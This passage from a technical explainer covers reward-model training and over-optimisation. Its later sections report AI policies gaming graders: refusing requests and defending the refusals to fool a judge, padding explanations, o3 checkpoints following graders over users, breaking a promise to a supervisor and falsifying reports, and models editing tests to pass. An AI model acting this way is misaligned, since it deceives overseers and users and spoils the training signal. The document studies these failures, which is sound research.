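Because the loss depends only on the difference between rewards for the same prompt, adding five points to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. An answer with a reward of 3 may therefore be worse than an answer with a reward of 1 to another prompt. This doesn't matter in GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it rules out a fixed cut-off such as "show the parent only answers above 2".

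The label also omits the size of the difference between the scores, so a 9 against a 2 counts the same as an 8 against a 6. If no label contradicts another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows. Noisy labels or a target below 1 limit this gap. When three of four physicians prefer the first answer and the target is 0.75, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1.

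When scores fall into a few grades, a *listwise* loss can compare an output with all the lower-graded ones at once. RecGPT-V2's agent judge first checks each quality of an output separately, then grades the whole output superior, average or bad. The developers turned a copy of this judge into a scalar reward model with outputs between 0 and 1. For an output *y*, they used the loss

−ln [*e*^*r*(*y*) / (*e*^*r*(*y*) + Σ *e*^*r*(*y*′))]

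where the sum runs over the outputs with lower grades. The loss compares superior outputs with average and bad ones, and average outputs only with bad ones.

The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* compares its listwise reward model with one that learned from each output separately. In the policy that wrote explanations for product recommendations, the listwise version raised the share that people rated as high quality from 37.6% to 40.7%. In the policy that predicted products a user might want, it raised the hit rate from 31.2% to 32.6%. These differences are modest, and the report gives no margins of error. The judge's accuracy also limits the method, since its verdicts on whether an explanation was superior matched people's about 70% of the time. The reward model outputs finer scores than the judge's three grades, but it has to infer the intermediate values from those grades.

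A developer with pointwise scores can also skip the pairs and train the reward model to predict each score directly, which is called *regression*. The usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the score. For correct-or-incorrect labels, the reward model predicts the probability *p* that an answer is correct, and the loss is −ln *p* for a correct answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for an incorrect one.

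Regression preserves the size of the gaps between scores, and it can show that all eight answers to a prompt are bad. But the reward model also learns differences in how generous the scorers are. If one physician would give an answer 7 and another would give it 5, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 6, and the model may learn to predict lower scores for topics that the stricter physician scored more often. Training on pairs avoids this problem if both scores in each pair come from the same physician.

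### Training a generative reward model to reproduce the scores

If the scorer wrote down its reasons, a generative reward model can learn to imitate them. If developers have only scores, they can still train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several assessments of the same answer, each ending in a predicted score, and GRPO reinforces the assessments whose predictions best match the scorer's score.

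The developer still has to decide how much credit a near miss deserves. Suppose the scorer gave an answer 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the reward model predicts 7. With an error of *e* points, four possible rewards are:

| Reward for the prediction | Formula | Predicting 7 when the score is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if *e* = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Absolute error | 1 − *e*/9 | 0.78 |
| Squared error | 1 − (*e*/9)² | 0.95 |
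| Squared agreement | (1 − *e*/9)² | 0.60 |

With exact match, a near miss of 7 gets no more reward than a prediction of 0, so a group of near misses gives the reward model no training signal. Exact match works well for correct-or-incorrect labels, which is what Aggarwal and colleagues used it for.

The other three give partial credit, but they encourage different predictions when the reward model is unsure. Suppose an answer is equally likely to have scored 3 or 9:

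| Reward for the prediction | Average reward for predicting 6 | Average reward for predicting 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0.50 |
| Absolute error | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Squared error | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Squared agreement | 0.44 | 0.56 |

When an output is equally likely to be scored 3 or 9, squared error gives the highest average reward for predicting the average, 6, while exact match and squared agreement give the highest average reward for predicting either 3 or 9. Absolute error gives the same average reward for any prediction from 3 to 9.

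Zhang and colleagues used squared agreement because, with absolute error, a model can get most of the reward by always predicting a score near the middle. Squaring lowers the reward for large errors, which they describe as putting more pressure on them, but each extra point of error lowers the reward by slightly less than the one before: 0.21 for the first, 0.19 for the second and 0.16 for the third. The formula discourages middling predictions mainly because it gives a high reward for being exactly right. The effect on any single mark is weaker in their experiment because they averaged the errors for five qualities before squaring.

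The best formula depends on how the developer will use the score. For training a policy, the average is usually more useful. An answer equally likely to deserve a 3 or a 9 should score lower than one that certainly deserves an 8, and squared error trains the reward model to score them that way.

### Meta's RLLM study

Aggarwal and colleagues tested a generative reward model most fully in an experiment Meta published in March 2026. They call the method RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model). Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues describe the same work more briefly in *RLLM*.

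The researchers trained the reward model, Qwen3-32B, with GRPO and the exact-match reward. Its training data was the balanced set of 18,774 answers that the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, had written and GPT-OSS-120B had marked. This took 128 high-end GPUs. They then trained the policy on 3,000 hard-to-verify problems, with no reference answers, and compared several sources of reward:

| Source of the reward | Parameters | Average on five mathematics competitions | Physics |
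|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Athene-RM, scalar | 8 billion | 29.8% | 13.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 8 billion | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| AceMath-RM, scalar, specialised in mathematics | 7 billion | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, generative, untrained as a judge | 8 billion | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, generative, untrained as a judge | 1.7 billion | 38.8% | 17.8% |
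| Qwen3-32B, generative, untrained as a judge | 32 billion | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, generative, no further training | 120 billion | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, generative, trained on the policy's answers | 32 billion | 43.4% | 18.8% |

The trained reward model beat the best scalar one by more than seven points in mathematics. But the scalar models were ready-made and much smaller, so format was only one of several differences. A fairer test would train a scalar version of Qwen3-32B on the same 18,774 examples. The generative Llama model beat Athene-RM but did slightly worse than the other two scalar models, so writing an assessment is not enough by itself to beat scalar models. The strongest evidence that reasoning helps is that Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own answers, beat scalar models four times its size.

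The benefit of training the reward model is less certain than the averages suggest. The policy scored 1.5 points higher with the trained Qwen3-32B than with the untrained one, but most of that gain came from one competition, where it scored 33.3% instead of 26.7%. Across the other four, the average difference was 0.3 points. Excluding that competition also reduces the lead of on-policy training over training on other models' answers, from 2.3 and 3.0 points to 1.3 in both cases. The policy still scored higher with on-policy data, but repeating the experiment could easily change the margin.

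The trained reward model did better than GPT-OSS-120B, the source of its labels. One possible explanation is that the reward model was trained on the policy's answers. Another is that GPT-OSS-120B may have seen reference answers when it labelled the training data, but it had none when it gave rewards directly.

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared reward models with rule-based checkers, this time giving the reward models reference answers. On the hard-to-verify problems, a policy trained with math-verify scored 35.7%, while one trained with a reward model scored 43.2%. On problems that math-verify could check, the scores were 39.6% and 40.9%. A developer who already has a reliable checking program would therefore gain little from a reward model, which takes far more computing power to run.

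In this experiment, showing the trained reward model the reference answer raised its judging accuracy by about ten points, to 92%. This did not improve the policy, which reached 43.2% with references and 43.4% without them.

The researchers did not train the reward model for open-ended requests, so their study leaves open whether training one on scored outputs also helps when there is no right answer. They had Qwen3-1.7B compare pairs of its own answers and used the average scores as rewards. On one set of difficult prompts, the trained policy's win rate rose from 6.4% to 8.5%, while with the best scalar reward model it was 6.0%. In creative writing, the scalar Athene-RM did slightly better, at 15.8% against 14.7%.

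### A verifier that made the policy worse

General-verifier, the ready-made 1.5-billion-parameter model that left a policy worse than before training, had agreed with human labels in 82.74% of cases on a deliberately hard test. The test consisted of the 168 cases in which math-verify and o3 had disagreed. Aggarwal and colleagues used this and two other verifiers to train Qwen3-4B-Base, once on problems with complicated answers and once on problems with simpler ones:

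| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Policy's average score after training on complicated answers | Policy's average score after training on simpler answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| math-verify | 5.95% | 16.3 | 28.7 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 82.74% | 9.5 | 29.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 31.8 | 30.5 |

When general-verifier provided the rewards on complicated answers, the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. Math-verify produced a better policy, even though its verdicts matched human judgments in only 5.95% of the test cases. That figure is low partly because the researchers chose only cases where math-verify's verdict differed from that of a much stronger model.

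Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training, but they also report that the same general-verifier raised the smaller policy's accuracy from 35.2% to 37.7% in the RLLM study, on a different set of hard-to-verify problems. The damage therefore seems to depend on which wrong answers a verifier accepts and how easily the policy can learn to produce them. A fixed test can miss these answers because the policy may not write them until training has begun.

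### Getting labels from programs

Programs can make labels much cheaper, even for tasks they cannot fully check. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs, each of which scores answers by features such as coherence or repetition. To compare two answers, a program scores both and votes for the higher one, or abstains if the scores are too close. They set each program's threshold for abstaining with 500 labelled pairs and kept the most accurate programs. A statistical model then weighted the votes by each program's reliability, which it estimated from patterns of agreement among the programs.

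The programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time on average across five datasets, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. The programs can also pass difficult pairs to a language model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this combination was five points more accurate than the language model alone and almost three times as fast.

Huang and colleagues then used program labels and GPT-4 labels to train two versions of the same 3-billion-parameter reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They did this for each of two datasets, with 20,000 pairs in each:

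| Dataset and source of labels | Labelling cost | Accuracy on the same dataset | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The program labels cost about 2% as much as GPT-4's labels and led to higher scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. But all four reward models were weak, since guessing would score about 50%. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the reward model trained on program labels for Prometheus scored 30.0%, compared with 38.8% for the one trained on GPT-4's labels.

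A program's faults are at least visible in its code. After a coding agent removed bonuses for lists and headings, adding decorative formatting changed 13.7% of the programs' verdicts, down from 23.1%. However, the decorated answers won slightly more often, 53.3% of the time compared with 48.9%. A more basic problem for medical advice is that a program can easily check whether an answer mentions hydration but would struggle to tell whether the advice about it is right. Program labels are therefore better suited to filtering out clearly bad answers than to judging medical accuracy.

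### Choosing which outputs to label

Labels from physicians are expensive, so it makes sense to choose the pairs the reward model will learn the most from. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze and colleagues used 30 open models to answer each prompt. A provisional reward model estimated the quality of each answer and how uncertain that estimate was. The researchers used these estimates to choose two answers per prompt, had a language model label the pair, and updated the provisional reward model before choosing the next batch.

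One of their methods, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair of answers whose quality could plausibly differ the most. Suppose the estimated quality of answer A is between 0.7 and 0.9, B's is between 0.2 and 0.4, and C's is between 0 and 1. A and B could differ by up to 0.7, but A and C could differ by up to 0.9, so the method sends A and C for labelling. The other method, DRTS, draws a random value from each answer's range and picks the answer with the highest value, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest.

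To test the resulting datasets, the researchers trained new reward models on them. They also trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the gains over the original model in percentage points. DTS, an older method, looks for the best answers and so tends to pair two good ones:

| Method of choosing pairs | Average gap in the judge's scores (1 to 5) | Reward model's gain | Policy's gain |
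|---|---|---|---|
| DTS | 0.27 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Random | 0.96 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The benefit for reward models is doubtful. When the researchers repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the reward models' average gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as with random pairs. Reward models also needed around 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset, so the sixfold reduction in labels that the researchers highlight applies to DPO. They suggest that variety matters more than large gaps when training a reward model.

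Variety among the models that wrote the answers also mattered. Using only the 15 largest models made the trained policies much worse, while using the five largest and five smallest together worked about as well as using all 30. This method saves labels but still requires generating many answers for each prompt, so it makes most sense when labels cost more than computing time.

Melikidze and colleagues also considered labeling the pairs with a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. It scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the language model they eventually chose, but in early experiments its labels made the trained policies significantly worse. Aggarwal and colleagues used the same reward model, which was the highest-ranked public model on that benchmark, but training with its rewards raised their policy's accuracy in mathematics by less than one point. A short trial run with each candidate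 is therefore a better basis for choosing a reward model than its leaderboard rank.

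## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward model

A policy trained against a reward model usually improves at first, because answers with high rewards tend to be good. Over-optimisation begins when the policy is mainly learning to write answers that the reward model overrates.

### Why the highest rewards are too high

Suppose the reward for an answer about the toddler's fever is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the policy writes 16 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, that answer's reward will be about 2.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.25 points above average. The other half of the apparent gain is error, because picking the highest reward favours answers whose errors happened to raise their reward as well as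 answers that are good.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that in this simple case more selection still raises quality, though by less than the reward suggests. Quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern. For example, they may be very large for answers the original policy almost never writes. If one answer in 1,000 is one the reward model greatly overrates, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including such an answer, and a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a policy that happens to write such an answer gets a high reward and then writes more like it.

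### The first over-optimisation curves

To study over-optimisation, researchers need a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]

π(*y*) is the trained policy's probability of producing output *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the original policy's. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy more often produces outputs that were rare under the original. Suppose the only change is that the share of outputs asking for the child's age rises from 50% to 90%. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

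Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but the chosen answers have a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* from the policy's unselected answers. This is 1.8 when *n* is 16 and 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.

Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people and defined true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the small models and measured the results with the large one. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality fitted two formulas:

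best-of-n: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The coefficient α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. The table shows the shape of the curves with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning:

| KL divergence | *d* | Gain with best-of-n | Gain with reinforcement learning |
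|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.55 |
| 400 | 20 | – | 1.01 |

In this example, best-of-n does best at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 150 answers per prompt. Sampling 22,000 answers per prompt gives only the same gain as sampling six. Reinforcement learning peaks at a much higher divergence, as it did in the experiments, so knowing a safe divergence for one method helps little in choosing one for the other.

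Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimise faster.

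A common precaution is to subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy diverges from its starting point. In these experiments, it worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, quality was the same with or without the penalty.

Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

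### How much training the labels can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain from training can be at most

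σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of labelled comparisons, and *p* is the chance that a given answer in the comparisons is also a possible answer to a new prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit, because the labels contain no more information about which answers are best.

The useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

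Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of *M*, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, at 0.990, but the square root of *M* fit much worse, at 0.803. Under either of the two better fits, returns diminish quickly.

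They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. More data may therefore have helped largely because the prompts were more varied. They also used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers instead of running reinforcement learning.

### Liu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning reward models

Gao and colleagues' reward models output a number without reasoning. Liu and colleagues used the same experimental design to test whether reward models that reason first are harder to exploit. Their scorer, GPT-OSS-120B, rated about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The answers came from various other models, and none came from the policies the researchers later trained.

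The researchers then trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the marks. They trained some to output the mark directly. They trained others to imitate the scorer's written reasoning first, and then trained them with GRPO and the squared-error reward. The GRPO training mainly reduced the share of malformed responses, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B were trained as policies against these reward models for up to 1,200 steps. During training, GPT-OSS-120B graded their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

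Most policies trained against reward models that gave a mark directly eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, while GPT-OSS-120B's marks for the same answers rose and then dropped sharply. Larger reward models delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter model did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty when training against that model did not prevent the drop either, at any of the four strengths tested.

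Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning models also approached the maximum reward, but this time the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The faster rise came from the strategy of refusing requests and defending the refusals. The Llama policy did this in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers read.

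The scorer's instructions already warned it about answers written to manipulate the mark, because the researchers had seen such answers in earlier trials. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to target this strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to recognise it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard is a popular test in which a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the test's difficult technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level, which the researchers attribute to differences between the original models.

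Comparing answers in pairs was no safer than scoring them one at a time. The researchers trained a reasoning reward model to choose the better of two answers, and it matched GPT-OSS-120B's choices 94.8% of the time. A Llama policy trained against it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, again by writing answers designed to mislead the judge. The training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores.

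### Agreement on a test set did not predict the result

Liu and colleagues also changed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. The table compares how well several reward models agreed with the scorer on a fixed test set with what happened in training. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance:

| Reward model | Agreement with the scorer | High marks from the scorer at the end of policy training? |
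|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained with GRPO only | 85.1 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained with GRPO only | 86.0 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning, first trained to imitate the scorer's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning, first trained to imitate the scorer's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

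Training against the reward model with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking that the scorer could detect, while training against one with nearly the lowest agreement produced a policy that the scorer rated highly. The two 4-billion-parameter models had opposite results even though their agreement differed by less than one point. As with general-verifier, a fixed test can fail to cover the answers that a policy learns to write during training.

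The rubrics came from GPT-OSS-120B itself. They raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only two points once the model had been trained, and they did not stop the policy from exploiting the trained model.

Reward models trained on longer reasoning produced better policies. Those trained on reasoning that averaged 43 tokens allowed the most severe reward hacking. Policies were better when the reasoning was about 200 tokens long, and the scorer rated them highest when it was about 980.

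Imitating the scorer's reasoning mattered most, possibly because a reward model that imitates the scorer closely also picks up its blind spots. A policy that exploits those blind spots will then get high scores from both models. A reward model trained without the scorer's reasoning makes more mistakes of its own, and the scorer can detect answers that exploit them. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it.

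High marks from the scorer were therefore not evidence of quality. Meta's RLLM experiments give more reason for optimism about reasoning reward models, because they measured the final result against answer keys, which would mark a persuasive wrong answer as wrong. Open-ended work has no answer key, and a second language model is a weak substitute if it can be misled in the same way as the scorer.

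### Errors among the answers with the highest rewards

If some reward model errors do much more harm than others, a developer can concentrate on fixing those. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the errors that matter are those among the best outputs. A reward model has to distinguish excellent answers from good ones, but confusing bad answers with mediocre ones does little harm.

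The argument starts from a known result about training with a KL penalty. The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each output by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. (This β is unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) With β = 0.1, the multiplier for an output with a reward of 1 is about 148 times the multiplier for an output with a reward of 0.5.

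To get an exact formula, Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions. They measure quality from 0 to 1, with the original policy's outputs spread evenly over the range, so its average is 0.5. They also assume that the reward model's errors only rearrange the ranking, so rewards are spread evenly over the same range. The average quality after training is then

∫₀¹ *q*(*u*) *e*^(*u*/β) d*u* / [β(*e*^(1/β) − 1)]

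where *q*(*u*) is the true quality of an output with reward *u*. The KL divergence depends only on β, so different kinds of error can be compared at the same divergence.

The formula makes the argument easy to test with numbers. The table gives the average quality, as a percentage, for a perfect reward model and for three kinds of error. In the first two, the reward model ranks part of the range in reverse order. In the third, it mistakes the worst 1% of outputs for the best and ranks everything else correctly:

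| KL divergence | No errors | Best 10% reversed | Worst 50% reversed | Worst 1% ranked top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 76.8 |
| 1.3 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 81.5 |
| 2.0 | 95.0 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 77.9 |
| 2.9 | 98.0 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 59.7 |
| 3.6 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 36.8 |

The second and third columns of results support the argument. Reversing the worst half lowers quality by at most about two points, and has almost no effect once the policy has moved far from its start. Reversing the best 10% lowers quality by up to eight points in the table and produces mild over-optimisation, with quality peaking at about 92.5% and then drifting down towards 90%.

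But the policy collapses only in the last column, and the cause is errors about very bad outputs. Misjudging one output in 100 is enough to push the policy well below its starting point of 50%. The weights in the formula depend on the reward, so the most damaging errors are those among the outputs with the highest *rewards*, whether those outputs are excellent or terrible. Liu and colleagues' policy found terrible ones. A developer who only improves the reward model's judgment of excellent answers would not fix this problem.

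Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea in practice, by using strong answers to improve rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then looked at a pair of answers and added criteria to distinguish them. Some pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the results with answers from Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. These are the results for medical questions:

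| Rubrics | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First version, written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Revised with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent answers from several models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

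Revising the rubric with one excellent pair instead of one good pair raised the win rate by about four points. The difference was about three points in finance and on one set of general prompts, but only 0.3 points on another set. Using more pairs produced larger gains, but it also added rounds of revision, so those gains are weaker evidence that the quality of the answers caused the improvement.

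GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers, and the same arrangement hid the problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The rise in HealthBench scores is more convincing than GPT-4.1's judgments because clinicians wrote that test's criteria. The results may also help explain why rubrics did not fix Liu and colleagues' reward model. Their rubrics were based only on the prompt and general marking rules, much like the first version of the rubrics here, which gave the lowest win rate.

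### Verifiers that err towards acceptance

Most studies of over-optimisation use a larger model as the ground truth, but that model can be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the exact quality of an explanation.

The task is to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. The system decides by applying a list of rules to ten features of the request, such as the tool and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. An explanation's true score is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), with small deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. *Precision* is the share of the features it cites that matter, and *recall*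 is the share of a minimal set that it cites.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with the exact score as its reward, then repeated the training with several flawed verifiers. One verifier checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to settle the decision. Suppose three features settle it and the policy cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the true score is 0.55, but the sufficiency check gives full marks. This verifier errs towards acceptance because it cannot detect padding.

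The policy's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, the researchers ran the training twice:

| Reward | True score after training | Steps (of 150) that taught the policy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
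| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 26 |
| Outdated copy of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's final score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a check on length would have missed the padding. Training against the recall-only verifier, which also ignores precision, led to the same behaviour.

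The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so every answer in a group got the same reward, and GRPO-style training needs differences in reward within a group. The outdated rules and the language model gave some wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and policies trained with them did about as well as those trained with the exact score.

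Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency check did so 20.8% of the time. They found that verifiers that err towards acceptance did 2.3 times as much damage as those that err towards rejection, at the same rate of ranking errors and number of useful training steps. Their explanation is that a verifier that accepts too much rewards a particular bad habit, which the policy can learn, whereas one that rejects too much mostly wastes good examples.

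The final scores are less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. A verifier with random errors in 15% of features, which affect about 80% of explanations, left the policy about as bad as the sufficiency check did. For a developer, the important difference is that the noisy verifier's own scores were low, so its run looked like a failure, while the run with the sufficiency check looked successful.

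In ten further sufficiency runs, which used a second implementation and a range of models and settings, the verifier harmed the policy every time, and seven of the effects were larger than two standard errors. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the tested explanations accounts for the smaller loss. The ratio, originally 2.3, became 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

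The padding policy still cited nearly everything when tested on 14 real sets of access rules. It got the highest overall score of all the policies, even though its precision was tied for the lowest, because the score happened to favour long lists of features on those rules.

Such an audit requires knowing what a bad answer might look like. A physician could easily anticipate padding and write padded answers about fever to test a reward model in advance. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have been much harder to anticipate.

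### Policies that reason about the grader

A policy can learn to hack a reward model without knowing anything about it, because the policy can write an overrated answer by chance and training will then reinforce it. But a capable model can also work out what its grader probably rewards and aim for that. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment site, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) reported that such reasoning became more common during the part of OpenAI's o3 training that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games.

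Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives a model's behaviour, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) measures the behaviour itself. The researchers took four versions of the model saved during the same o3 training run, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. If both copies then write code in the same style, the grader's preference makes no difference, but if each copy uses the style its grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

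Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. Results changed much less between versions when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

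A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without it. After reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify a report.

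Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, a cheating version of GPT-OSS-120B shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

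If training has this effect on a medical policy, its good answers during training might depend on its expecting to be graded, and physicians' tests might not show how it answers when it does not. However, the evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways. The cheating models learned from program tests, and the study does not examine whether a learned reward model has the same effect. A model can also reason about a grader without exploiting it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, quoted in a critical LessWrong post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, wrote that successful reward hacking had stayed very rare over the period they studied and that such reasoning does no harm in itself.

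## Monitoring the run and deciding when to stop or relabel

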